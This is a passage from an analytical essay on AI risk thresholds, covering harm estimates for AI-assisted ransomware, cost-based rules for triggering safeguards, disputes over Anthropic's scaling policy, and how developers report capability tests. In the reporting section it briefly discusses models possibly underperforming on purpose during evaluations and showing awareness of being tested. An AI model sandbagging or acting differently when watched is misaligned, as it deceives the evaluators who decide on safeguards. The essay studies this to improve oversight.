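The calculation also leaves out two potentially large effects. First, it applies the higher success rate only to the extra attempts. If existing ransomware gangs' success rate also rose from 50% to 60%, that would add another $20 billion in harm. Second, defenders can use AI too. Anterola and colleagues calculate that even if defenders cancelled out all the added harm from the simple attacks, about $18 billion would remain.

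The paper sets a limit of $1 billion a year, a figure taken from California's AI law, although the law applies it to a single incident. Even with the lowest baseline, the estimated harm from public access is $13.6 billion. With the central baseline, the harm would fall below the limit only if safeguards cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public service gives them. The paper estimates that limiting the model to vetted customers would reduce the harm to $0.32 billion, but it has no source for how well the vetting would work. If attackers got just over three times as much access as the paper assumes, the harm would exceed the limit.

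They finally propose a pass-fail threshold, which they say doesn't depend on the dollar figures. It requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete the whole range with a budget of 100 million tokens. To guard against a lucky run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. But with the interval they chose, a single success meets this requirement, however many attempts the model had. A model with a true completion rate of 5% would have a 40% chance of triggering the rule in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50, so the rule's strictness depends largely on the number of attempts. Requiring the lower end to be above 5% would guard against luck, and would take three successes in ten attempts.

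They saw no feasible way to model the harm from automated AI research, so they proposed a limit on the speed of progress instead. The limit is reached when progress runs at five times the earlier trend for at least three months.

### Why there is no figure for biology

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and decided that there was too little evidence to give a number. For cybercrime, there is at least some data on attempts, success rates and damage. For sophisticated biological attacks, the number of attempts in modern times is close to zero, nobody has observed a complete success, and the casualties are hypothetical. Experts can still give estimates, but no one can check them against actual attacks.

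Each existing study covers part of the problem. A RAND exercise in 2024 found no significant difference between attack plans that teams made with and without the language models of the time, but it assessed whole plans, not individual stages. In Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4 raised people's scores for written protocols by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, while Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the differences could be due to chance.

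AI has helped most with information, while the hardest stages are physical or need practical skill, which is somewhat reassuring. If one practical stage has a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, the whole project can't have a better chance than that, however good the information is. But this argument is weaker if attackers have several ways past an obstacle. Three independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 27% chance that at least one works. Automated laboratories and biological design tools may also be lowering the practical barriers.

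The paper describes a threshold that would apply if the data existed. Experts would estimate AI's effect on every stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. Stronger safeguards would follow if the chance of success rose by more than a set factor, such as two, in at least a tenth of the simulated results, and if the gains came at the hardest stages. Declining to publish a figure until the data exist seems right, as long as readers don't take its absence to mean that the risk is low.

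### Checking the step from score to success

Translating a test score into real-world success is the weakest part of all these models. Group A and Group B had the same information about the same exercise, and their answers differed by nearly a factor of two. Anterola and colleagues found a bigger gap in their own work. They took their 60% success rate for attacks on large companies from the test range, but got 8.4% when they instead multiplied estimates for the separate stages, mostly borrowed from the SaferAI ransomware scenario.

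Part of the gap arises because the model starts with a foothold inside the network on the range, so it skips the first stage. Leaving that stage out of the multiplication raises 8.4% to about 14%, which is still only about a quarter of 60%. The range also has no active defenders, and the borrowed stages describe a different kind of attack. Replacing 60% with 8.4% would reduce the $18 billion for attacks on large companies to $2.5 billion.

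More realistic test ranges could reduce this uncertainty. If testers added defenders and recorded success at each stage as well as overall, they could check whether multiplying the stage success rates gives the overall rate. They would still have to guess how well a simulated company represents a real one.

Uplift trials can test experts' forecasts as well as the AI. The median forecast for the Active Site laboratory trial was about five times the actual success rate of novices with AI, so an expected-harm model built on that forecast would have started with the same error. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before cyber uplift trials begin, so that they can use the results to check whether their method works. But no trial can recruit state hackers for a realistic espionage campaign or test a model that doesn't exist yet.

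The third source is real incidents. In 2025 the SaferAI group considered reports of AI incidents too scarce for statistics. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that incident records now show recurring harm, so this is starting to change. Even a long list of incidents leaves out most failed attacks, which a modeller needs to calculate a success rate, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Attackers, defences and AI models also change at the same time, which makes it hard to tell what caused a rise in incidents.

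Incidents are most useful for testing large predictions. One of SaferAI's ransomware risk models predicts that once AI models saturate BountyBench, a test based on real software flaws, the number of attacks that both encrypt and steal data will rise substantially per gang. Security companies should be able to see an increase of that size, so if it doesn't happen after AI models saturate the test, something in the risk model is wrong.

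### Do the numbers give guesses a false precision?

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says there is little guidance on how to present estimates of AI risk, and warns against "premature closure around simplified risk scores". A figure in dollars looks like a measurement, and people tend to repeat it without its caveats. Anterola and colleagues give their main result to four digits, as "USD 67.90B", although the high end of the range for the baseline behind it is ten times the low end. They warn several times that the figures are illustrative, but they don't carry the uncertainty through to the result, which the SaferAI method requires.

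Defenders of risk models reply that a threshold depends on the same guesses but leaves them implicit. In the three-stage example, a developer that sets a cutoff of 0.5 on the middle stage accepts up to $250 million of expected harm a year, whether or not it has done the calculation. Once the numbers are public, someone who thinks there are 1,000 attempts a year instead of 100 can dispute that figure and recalculate the expected harm.

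This reply is only partly right, because some thresholds need fewer guesses. A developer need not know how many criminals there are, or how much damage they do, before deciding to add safeguards when a model first completes a whole simulated attack. It does have to guess both to claim that a model below the threshold poses an acceptable risk. Google DeepMind makes that claim for models that reach none of its capability levels, so the reply fully applies to its framework.

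The objection is stronger when a smaller error in the guesses would change the conclusion. For public access to a model like Mythos Preview, the central estimate would have to be 68 times too high before the true harm fell below $1 billion a year. The false precision of "67.90" matters little there, because $10 billion or $200 billion would lead to the same conclusion. For access by vetted customers, the estimate is $0.32 billion, and an error of about a factor of three would put the true harm above $1 billion. That estimate is also based on unsourced figures, so it is not evidence that vetting is sufficient.

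Simple changes in presentation would remove much of the problem. The developer in the example could write "roughly $20 million to $1 billion a year, or about 1.5 times the harm without AI" and list which inputs came from data and which from judgement. These changes wouldn't fix an estimate for biological weapons, because the range would also be a guess that no record of attacks could correct. In that case, a developer can still publish what it has measured at each stage and leave the total blank.

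## Deciding when graded evidence should switch on safeguards

A developer that has estimated a probability, or a range for the expected harm, still has to decide whether to switch on a filter or delay a release. It can turn the estimate into a decision by comparing the consequences of taking these precautions unnecessarily with the consequences of failing to take them when they are needed.

### A rule based on the cost of each mistake

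Let p be the probability that a model is over the threshold. C is the loss from adding safeguards when the model is under the threshold, such as lost sales and harmless biology questions that the filter blocks. M is the loss from leaving safeguards out when the model is over the threshold, which is the harm they would have prevented minus the losses they would have caused.

The first mistake has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C and the second an expected cost of p × M. The developer should act when the second is larger:

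p × M > (1 − p) × C

This rearranges to

p > C / (C + M)

The table applies the rule to the test of 200 tasks, using the flat prior and treating the tasks as independent. On those assumptions, a model that solves 92 tasks has a 13% chance of being over the 50% cutoff.

| Cost of a missed danger, compared with an unneeded safeguard | Act above | Solved tasks at which safeguards start | Safeguards for the model that solved 92? |
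|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | About 100 | No |
| 3 times | 25% | 96 | No |
| 20 times | 5% | 89 | Yes |
| 100 times | 1% | 84 | Yes |

A developer that adds safeguards only when the score reaches the cutoff in effect treats missing a danger and adding unnecessary safeguards as equally bad. A developer that requires 95% confidence before clearing a model in effect treats missing a danger as 19 times as bad, though few people who choose 95% have that ratio in mind.

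The rule treats every model over the cutoff as equally dangerous and every model under it as harmless. If harm rises smoothly with ability, the developer should instead compare the expected harm with and without the safeguards. The rule also depends on the developer having to decide now. If the model can stay unreleased for a week while another test settles the matter, waiting may do less damage than either mistake.

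The threshold also depends on how well the safeguards work. Suppose they cost $10 million whether or not the model needs them, and a dangerous model without them would do $210 million of harm. If they prevent all of that harm, M is $200 million and the developer should use them when the probability that the model is dangerous is above 5%. If they prevent only half, M is $95 million and the threshold rises to 9.5%.

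The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. A company that counted only a tenth of the harm, because the public would bear the rest, would put M at $11 million and add safeguards only above 48%. It would be following the rule correctly, but the model that solved 92 tasks would still have no safeguards.

### Safeguards that tighten in steps

The developer can apply the same reasoning to each safeguard separately. In this invented example, a dangerous model with no safeguards would do $1 billion of harm. Each row adds a safeguard to those above it, and the last column is the extra cost divided by the extra harm prevented.

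| Safeguard | Extra cost | Extra harm prevented if the model is dangerous | Worth adding above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of use | $10 million | $400 million | 2.5% |
| Filters on dangerous topics | $40 million | $400 million | 10% |
| Access for vetted customers only | $45 million | $150 million | 30% |
| No release | $40 million | $50 million | 80% |

At a probability of 13%, the developer would monitor the model and filter its answers but sell it to anyone. Allowing for weak elicitation raised the probability to 57% in the earlier calculation, and at that level the developer would restrict the model to vetted customers.

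Introducing safeguards in four steps makes less depend on each decision. If a single threshold triggers every safeguard, a small change in the estimate can decide whether the company loses a whole product, so its staff have a strong reason to dispute that change. The disadvantage of using steps is that there are four thresholds to dispute, and the company must have the later safeguards ready before they are needed.

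Governments could also tighten rules in steps. Anthropic set a goal of publishing proposals for a "regulatory ladder", a series of policies that get stricter as risk increases.

### What a fixed trigger prevents

The probability and both costs are open to argument, and the people who estimate them may be under pressure to meet a launch date. A fixed trigger removes most of this argument because the company commits to it before knowing which result would suit it. If a company says in January that it will add filters to any model that solves half the tasks, then in June it only has to count the solved tasks.

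Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, describe how, without that discipline, staff can dismiss the first warnings as false positives and put their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal, especially when a deadline is close. They may even design new tests to support the dismissal, which then distort later estimates of the danger.

Outsiders can also check a fixed trigger without assessing the company's view of its own costs. They need only the score and a way to confirm that the filter is on.

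A public requirement can get a large company to do tedious work. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) credits Anthropic's old policy with protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) that the company would not otherwise have achieved. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's, so he is not a natural defender of the old version. He explains that, besides good filters, the company needed teams with other priorities to build the filters into its products, keep them cheap to run, deal with wrongly blocked customers, rule on exemption requests and get business partners to use them. The policy gave all of those teams the same public goal.

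A trigger can also give people outside the company a common moment to act. Anthropic had hoped to take the evidence to competitors and governments when a model reached an important threshold, and ask them to require safeguards too. If a score instead rises from 46% to 52% over a summer, there is no obvious time for them to act.

These advantages don't guarantee that the trigger is strict enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive announced voluntary steps, including a new fixed rule. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier of capabilities before using it for research to make future models more capable. The rule requires no estimate of danger, and anyone with access to the company's records could check the dates. But Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the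 frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He imagines six more generations of Claude during a period of rapid self-improvement, for which the waits would total only 12 weeks. Amodei called the rule an experiment and a small first step.

### The dispute over pre-specified tests

Anthropic's original promise had the form "if a model can do this, then we will do that". The company loosened the condition in October 2024 and the promised response in February 2026. The arguments for the two changes are different, though people often discuss them as one retreat.

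Under the first version, a model triggered the rule for autonomous abilities if it passed at least half of a set of tasks. Under the October 2024 version, staff chose the tests, ran them and argued in a report that the model was far enough below the threshold. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy then decided whether the argument was convincing.

One critic objected that the trigger now depended on the judgement of two executives, at least one of whom had a strong incentive to release the model. The critic also noticed that the ability to replicate autonomously had previously required stricter safeguards but now required only further evaluation.

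A defender replied that the first version had not fully specified its tests either, and had not promised to design them before training. The defender also said that the executives' decision was an extra check, because under the new process they could reject their staff's argument that a model was safe but could not overrule a finding that it was dangerous. The critic accepted both corrections but still thought the first version had at least aimed at an objective trigger, although it let Anthropic decide afterwards that a test had been too conservative.

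The new version was stricter in one respect, because it made an unclear result a reason for safeguards. But nobody can check "far enough below" the way an outsider who saw the results could have checked "at least half of the tasks". Anthropic could have named the tests and the score in advance and still required a written argument for any model that came close.

Letting companies change their tests is useful. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic replaced some placeholder tests with ones it considered more accurate. A company that could never do this would have to base its decisions on tests it knew to be worse. It could deal with that by running both sets and explaining any difference in the results.

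### The dispute over the pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause with more flexible responses. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the pledge as a "binary trigger".

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz criticized Anthropic for abandoning many of its commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that in almost every conversation about the policy, Anthropic employees had described it as an explicit commitment that he should hold the company to. GovAI points out that a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. It adds that Anthropic gave the impression that the pledge was binding and failed to correct this impression.

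Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He defends the change on its merits, arguing mainly that the pledge was affecting the company's judgement. The next thresholds would have required Anthropic to protect its models' weights from state-backed hackers, and its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way for Anthropic to build such protection in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting its models so much that the effect would be similar.

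Everyone involved knew that finding a model had crossed a threshold could do Anthropic enormous damage. Karnofsky felt great pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he didn't want to keep taking that risk.

He also doubts that a pause by one company would help. If the evidence of danger were still ambiguous, he expects other developers would see an opportunity and the public would think Anthropic was raising a false alarm. GovAI takes a similar view. Anthropic could pause and fall behind, use the escape clause and play down the risk, or drop the pledge openly, and GovAI considers the last option the best. But it also thinks that a real pause would have been a credible warning, and that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while justifying a release would not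 get the same reaction.

The argument continued into the autumn. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, listed the loss of the unilateral commitments among its failings. Amodei replied that the company had needed the flexibility.

Karnofsky argues persuasively against promises that a company can keep only by stopping work for years. The company will probably drop such a promise, and until it does, its staff have a reason to misread their own tests. But this doesn't justify a vague threshold, because staff who feel pressure to report "not crossed" need one that is harder to reinterpret. Anthropic could have relieved much of this pressure by promising smaller steps while keeping its tests and cutoffs fixed.

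Later events complicate both sides' case. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. A company can evidently hold back products after withdrawing its pledge to pause. But this pause applied to releases, and Amodei still considers a pause in development infeasible and undesirable. A voluntary pause is also harder for rivals and governments to anticipate than one tied to a published threshold.

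### How a line can distort the work around it

A developer can justify a cutoff of 50% over one of 45% only by judging how reliable the test is and how harmful it would be to switch on safeguards unnecessarily or leave them off when they are needed. Most published cutoffs are not accompanied by either judgment.

A threshold can also lead companies to focus on whatever satisfies it. To meet its stricter security standard, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its network, which make it harder to steal the very large files that hold a model's weights. Karnofsky thinks this was a fairly good bet, but worries that the company neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of threats. From this and the jailbreak work, he concludes that a public goal works best if it is ambitious but achievable.

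Karnofsky also draws a lesson from the "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where Anthropic could not show whether the risk was low or high. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that a company would reach early enough to prevent harm but late enough to persuade governments.

How likely danger must be before acting depends partly on how much harm a false alarm would do. A company that already has filters might reasonably switch them on at a 5% chance of danger. A government considering a ban on a whole class of models would do much more harm if it were wrong, so it might wait until the chance reaches 50%. One trigger can't suit both, which makes a threshold less likely to get everyone to act at the same time. If the company publishes its probability estimate, each can apply its own trigger.

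### A simulation of late detection

Bova and colleagues built a mathematical model to study how late a developer might notice that it has crossed a threshold. They put danger on a single scale from 0 to 10 and assume that AI systems move up it by one unit in each time step. Tests cover the scale, and their sensitivity r(u) at each level u determines how likely they are to detect danger there. A test never reports a danger that doesn't exist. The developer's estimate is the highest level that any test has detected, so it can be too low but never too high. If the true level is y, the chance that the estimate has reached some lower level x is

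P(estimate ≥ x) = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with u running from x to y

If the sensitivity is a constant k, this becomes 1 − e^(−k(y − x)). The researchers set the threshold at 5 and compared two developers, one with tests four times as sensitive as the other's.

| | Average delay, sensitive tests | Average delay, weaker tests | Never detected, sensitive tests | Never detected, weaker tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
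| Equal testing at all levels | 0.5 steps | 1.5 steps | Almost never | Just under 10% |
| Little testing above level 6 | Just under 0.5 steps | 1.27 steps | About 10% | 40% |

The delays count only the crossings that the developer eventually notices, so the weaker tests seem to get faster in the second row even though they miss four times as many crossings. When the researchers moved the threshold higher, into the range with little testing, both developers missed the crossing more than 80% of the time.

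They also tried the opposite arrangement, with nearly all the testing above level 6. The developer then badly underestimated the danger all the way up to the threshold, and the delay grew by about one step. It could eventually detect the crossing, but it had seen no trend that would have prompted it to prepare.

In another scenario, competition reduces funding for new tests as models become more valuable. The estimates are good at first because the early tests were well funded. Then the models become too capable for those tests to measure accurately, and a large error appears just past the threshold. By then, people may trust the estimates.

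Bova and colleagues conclude that a developer should divide its budget between tests near the ability of current models and tests of more severe dangers. If it spends everything on the first kind, it will underestimate the danger by a growing amount. If it tests only at a distant threshold, it can't see models approaching that threshold and may cut its spending because nothing seems to be changing. A developer that starts testing late has to spend more in less time and knows less about what to test.

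This is a good argument against testing only at the threshold, but it also applies to graded estimates. The researchers' figures fit a sensitivity of 2 for the better tests and 0.5 for the weaker ones. With a constant sensitivity k, the average estimate settles about 1/k below the true level, so the weaker tests would average roughly 3 when the true level was 5. A cost-based rule that used the raw estimate would also trigger safeguards late. The developer could compensate by lowering its trigger from 5 to 3, and would then have a 63% chance of acting by the time the true level reached 5.

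The numbers are illustrative, and real tests do produce false alarms. The researchers looked at evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another organization that tests AI models, but could not work out sensitivities from them. They say their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Their work explains how delays can arise but doesn't show how long they are at any actual company.

### Fixing the rule and publishing the estimate

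A developer can fix its decision rule in advance and apply it to a graded estimate. METR's 2024 protocol did this by comparing a continuous score with thresholds for particular actions. Bova and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung to estimate a model's risk from data on harm and set a limit above which that risk is intolerable. The Frontier Model Forum thinks limits on risk could be a more direct basis for decisions once reliable estimates exist, but it leaves open how these limits should work alongside limits on ability.

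The developer in the running example could announce before its test that it will switch on filters if the probability that its model is over the cutoff exceeds 25%. That still leaves it a lot of freedom, because it could calculate very different probabilities from the same 92 solved tasks.

| How the developer calculates the probability | Result | Safeguards with a 5% trigger | Safeguards with a 25% trigger |
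|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tasks, flat prior | 13% | Yes | No |
| Tasks in groups of five, flat prior | 22% | Yes | No |
| The same groups, with 0 to 10 points for weak elicitation | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| The same groups, with a forecast of 40%, give or take 5 points, instead of the flat prior | 2% | No | No |

A developer that can choose its method after seeing the score can get almost any decision it wants. So it has to fix the whole calculation beforehand, including the prior, the allowance for elicitation, and the probability that triggers action. For new tests, Bova and colleagues suggest writing down in advance what results to expect if current estimates are accurate and what to expect if they are biased, which would make surprising results harder to explain away.

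The ratio of costs is harder to protect because no experiment can prove it wrong. A developer that lowers it from 20 to 3 raises its trigger from 5% to 25%. Since the public would bear most of the harm, the developer shouldn't set the ratio alone. A regulator could set it, or at least require the developer to publish it. A law would also apply to competitors, which would answer the main objection to strict consequences. Amodei now proposes legislation that would include audits and speed limits on AI progress.

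Even a complete rule provides no way to detect dishonest inputs. Weak elicitation lowers the score before the rule is applied, and a developer can also postpone the test until after it has started using the model internally. Outside evaluators with access to the model could catch some of this. GovAI complains that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. It suggests, among other things, requiring the board of directors to approve the deployment of any model above a certain level of ability.

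Finally, a company can change the rule. Karnofsky began pushing for Anthropic's new version in February 2025 and needed a year to get it adopted. He wants such changes to take some effort but doesn't want people to assume that every loosening is bad. A company could meet both concerns by applying a looser rule only to models it has not yet begun to test.

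## Writing the report and judging one written by others

Outsiders can check whether a developer followed its own rule only if they can see the numbers it used. A good report also lets readers work out a different answer if they disagree with the developer, for example about how well the testers elicited the model's abilities.

### A checklist for one result

For each important test, a reader needs:

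- The verdict, worded as "crossed", "ruled out" or "inconclusive", and the safeguards that follow from it.
- The score as a count, such as 92 of 200.
- An interval, with a note on which errors it covers.
- The number of tasks, the number of groups they fall into and the number of attempts at each. If one success in several attempts counts as a solution, the report should say so.
- The human baseline: who the people were, how many took part, and what time and tools they had.
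- The elicitation: which version of the model the testers used, whether its safeguards were off, what tools and token budget it had, and how they checked for deliberate underperformance.
- The cutoff, the reason for it and the date when the developer set it.
- Earlier models' scores on the same version of the test.
- The result that would have changed the conclusion.

The last item is the best check on the developer's reasoning. If no score could have changed the verdict, the test did not affect it, however precisely the developer reports the result. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 despite its high scores on the automated tests, so a reader has to ask what expert findings would have changed that judgment.

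The developer whose model solved 92 of 200 tasks could publish this:

> The model has not crossed the threshold.

Or it could publish this, in about 80 words:

> The result is inconclusive. The model solved 92 of 200 tasks (46%), with one attempt each, full tools and no safeguards. The 95% interval is 39% to 63%, which allows for related tasks and for weak elicitation lowering the score by up to 10 points. Before testing, we set the cutoff at 50%, the average score of 20 human experts. The previous three models scored 16%, 26% and 36%. We would have ruled out that the model crossed the cutoff if it had solved 70 tasks or fewer. We are treating it as over the cutoff.

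The verdict differs because this developer must rule out a crossing before it can report "not crossed". The figure of 70 tasks comes from the same assumptions as the interval. With that many tasks, a score of 35%, plus 5 points for elicitation and 1.645 standard errors, comes to just under 50%.

Readers can now recalculate the result using their own assumptions, which they couldn't do if the report gave only "not crossed". On the developer's assumptions, there is a 57% chance that the model's true rate is at or above the cutoff. A reader who suspects that better elicitation could add up to 20 points would put the chance at 77%. A reader who accepts the developer's allowance for elicitation but thinks the cutoff should have been 40% would put it at 97%.

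Sample tasks, the graders' error rates and the pattern of failures won't fit in eighty words. They can go in an appendix, or in a private version if publishing them would be dangerous.

### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published a much fuller list in August 2025 as STREAM, a standard for how developers should report tests in chemistry and biology. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard comes with a three-page template.

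STREAM asks a developer to connect each test to a threat and give an example of a test question. The developer should also explain the grading and the elicitation, report the uncertainty in the score, and describe the human baseline or justify not having one. STREAM also asks how long the people who interpreted the results had before the release, and whether they disagreed. A conclusion that staff reached in two days, with some of them objecting, deserves less trust than one they all reached in a month, even if the scores are the same.

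A developer can satisfy a reporting standard with a bad test, but at least readers can then see that the test was bad.

The first version of STREAM is mainly about benchmarks, so it fits expert judgments less well. For judgments like those behind Anthropic's CB-2 verdict, the equivalent of "92 of 200" would be the number of experts, their hours with the model, each person's rating and the reasons for any disagreement. A median alone can hide the rating of one specialist who noticed something the others missed.

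### What three companies put up front

Most people read only the summary of a long report, and perhaps the headings, so they may learn only the verdict even if the report contains every item on the checklist. The table compares what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote about cyberattacks in the summaries and headings of three reports from autumn 2026.

| Report | What the summary or headings tell a reader | What the reader still has to look for |
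|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 (November) | Astra and Sol both meet the Critical threshold and are the most capable models OpenAI has released for cyber tasks | How far each model is over the threshold, and how much they differ |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September) | Mythos 5.1 does substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests, including four that Anthropic names | The size of the gap, the exceptions, and what score would call for stronger safeguards |
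| Google, Gemini 4 Argon (October) | Separate sections cover threat models, the capability threshold, elicitation and outside testing | The scores, the cutoffs and any check for deliberate underperformance |

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests behind the verdict in each area of risk from "additional informational assessments", so a reader can tell which scores mattered. Its headings describe the main biology tests as "used to assess" a level, but the main cyber tests only as "used to inform the assessment". This fits how OpenAI handled the original Astra in August, when it based its conclusion on expert assessments as well as test results. A reader who wants to check a Critical verdict in cybersecurity therefore needs the experts' reasons as well as the scores.

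OpenAI's labels don't show which of two models at the same level is more capable. In July, OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna as High in cybersecurity and biology. In November, it gave GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol the same ratings as each other in those two areas, but only Astra met the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

A label can also stay the same while the evidence changes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that the new models did slightly worse than their predecessors on the tests for High biological capability and made a little progress on the tests for Critical. Their rating stayed at High. He worries that the models may have underperformed on purpose, partly because OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. He doubts they belong at Critical in biology but isn't sure. When a newer model scores lower, the developer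 should explain whether the ability, the test or the model's effort changed.

Anthropic's September summary names four tests: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. It compares Mythos 5.1 with Opus 5, but how much that tells readers depends on what they already know about Opus 5. Anthropic had introduced Opus 5 in July with another comparison, saying it was no more capable overall than Fable 5. From these statements, readers can learn how the models rank but not how much any of them could do. Reporting a single count for each model would fix this. The summary also lacks a cutoff, but that is a problem with Anthropic's policy, which has no threshold for cyberattacks.

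Google has moved towards fuller reports. In *Claude Opus 4.5* (late 2025), Mowshowitz complained that Google had only briefly summarized its tests for Gemini 3 Pro and had withheld many of the results. He found the same fault less often in Anthropic's 150-page report on Opus 4.5. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has more than 90 pages, including seven on cybersecurity.

The headings show that Google treats its areas of risk differently. The chapter on biological and chemical weapons has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance", while the cyber chapter has no section with that title. The cyber testers may still have addressed the problem, and a reader can check the rest of the chapter for it. The biology chapter also has an assessment against "tracked capability levels", which Google introduced in its April framework to capture significant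 risks that may appear at abilities below its main thresholds. The cyber chapter lists only the main assessment.

One of Google's headings in the chapter on loss of control reads "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". "Significant" could mean either large or too big to be due to chance. A speed-up of 1.3 times might be significant in one sense and not in the other, so a heading like this needs a number and an interval next to it.

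Developers also need to say when they change a published result. OpenAI's cards include a change log. On 22 September, OpenAI recorded that it had corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical questions, because of a faulty set-up. It had also updated some of its alignment tests, and it published Astra's results on the new versions. Without those results, a reader comparing Astra with a later model might have mistaken a change in the tests for a difference between the models.

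### Counts from outside testers

Two weeks after OpenAI published its GPT-6.2 card, AISI released its own results for a harder cyber range called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network whose designers had modelled the likely threats, reviewed the security and not planted any route for an attacker. The network in "The Last Ones", by contrast, was small and weakly defended.

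According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models solved the range in every completed run, without human help, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, because an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth. AISI's wording is careful because "completed" excludes the stopped run.

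The estimate of GPT-6 Astra's success rate depends on how AISI treats that lost run. If AISI leaves it out, the score is 11 of 11, and under a flat prior there is a 95% chance that the model's true success rate is above 78%. If AISI counts it as a failure, the score is 11 of 12 and the 78% drops to 68%. Leaving the run out is right if the fault had nothing to do with the model, but readers can judge that only if the tester reports which runs it excluded and why.

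For GPT-6.2 Astra, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 79%, but this bound is for repeated attacks on one network. Twelve runs on a single range give much less evidence about a different company's network than one run on each of twelve ranges would. The range is also saturated, so it can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra.

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled and says the results don't reflect what the models would do with the safeguards on. To estimate the risk from the public version, a reader needs a separate result for how well the safeguards work.

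Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, published counts for the older GPT-5.6 Sol in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The results show how much the choice of test matters.

| Test | Solved | Share | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber challenges | 19 of 197 | 10% | 6% to 14% |
| CyScenarioBench, long attack scenarios | 7 of 11 | 64% | 35% to 85% |
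| Atomic challenges, medium and hard | 22 of 22 | 100% | 85% to 100% |

Sol would fall below a 50% cutoff on the first test and above it on the third, and the second would be inconclusive. The intervals treat the tasks as independent, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. Irregular counted an Atomic challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once, so readers need to know the number of attempts.

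Irregular also found that Sol could discover and exploit serious flaws, unknown to the software's makers, in several real systems. OpenAI had placed Sol at High, below Critical. Both findings can be right, because OpenAI's Critical level requires attacks on many well-defended systems, and a model that solves a tenth of a hard set of challenges can succeed against some real targets and fail against most. Either finding alone would probably give a reader a mistaken picture of the model.

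### How the companies' frameworks scored

A company should state in its safety framework how much risk it is willing to accept, because even a complete test report doesn't include this. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they published the score, supporting quotations and their reasons.

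Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve companies would have scored 54%.

| Area | Median score | Best practice found in any framework, combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

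The scores on risk tolerance are the most relevant to interpreting a test result. Stelling and colleagues wanted each company to define the most risk it would accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. Every company scored below 25%. The companies' thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. If a developer with such a framework reports a 13% chance that its model is over a threshold, readers can't tell whether the developer considers that too high.

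Stelling and colleagues give two reasons for stating the limit openly. A company that doesn't state a limit still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't easily examine it. Stating the limit also makes it obvious when the company relaxes it. Stelling and colleagues ask companies to connect the limit to two kinds of measurement, one for the risk and one for the safeguards. For example, a company might promise that if a model solves half of a set of dangerous tasks, its filters must stop 99% of expert attempts to get round them. The company would then have to explain why those two numbers together keep the risk below its limit.

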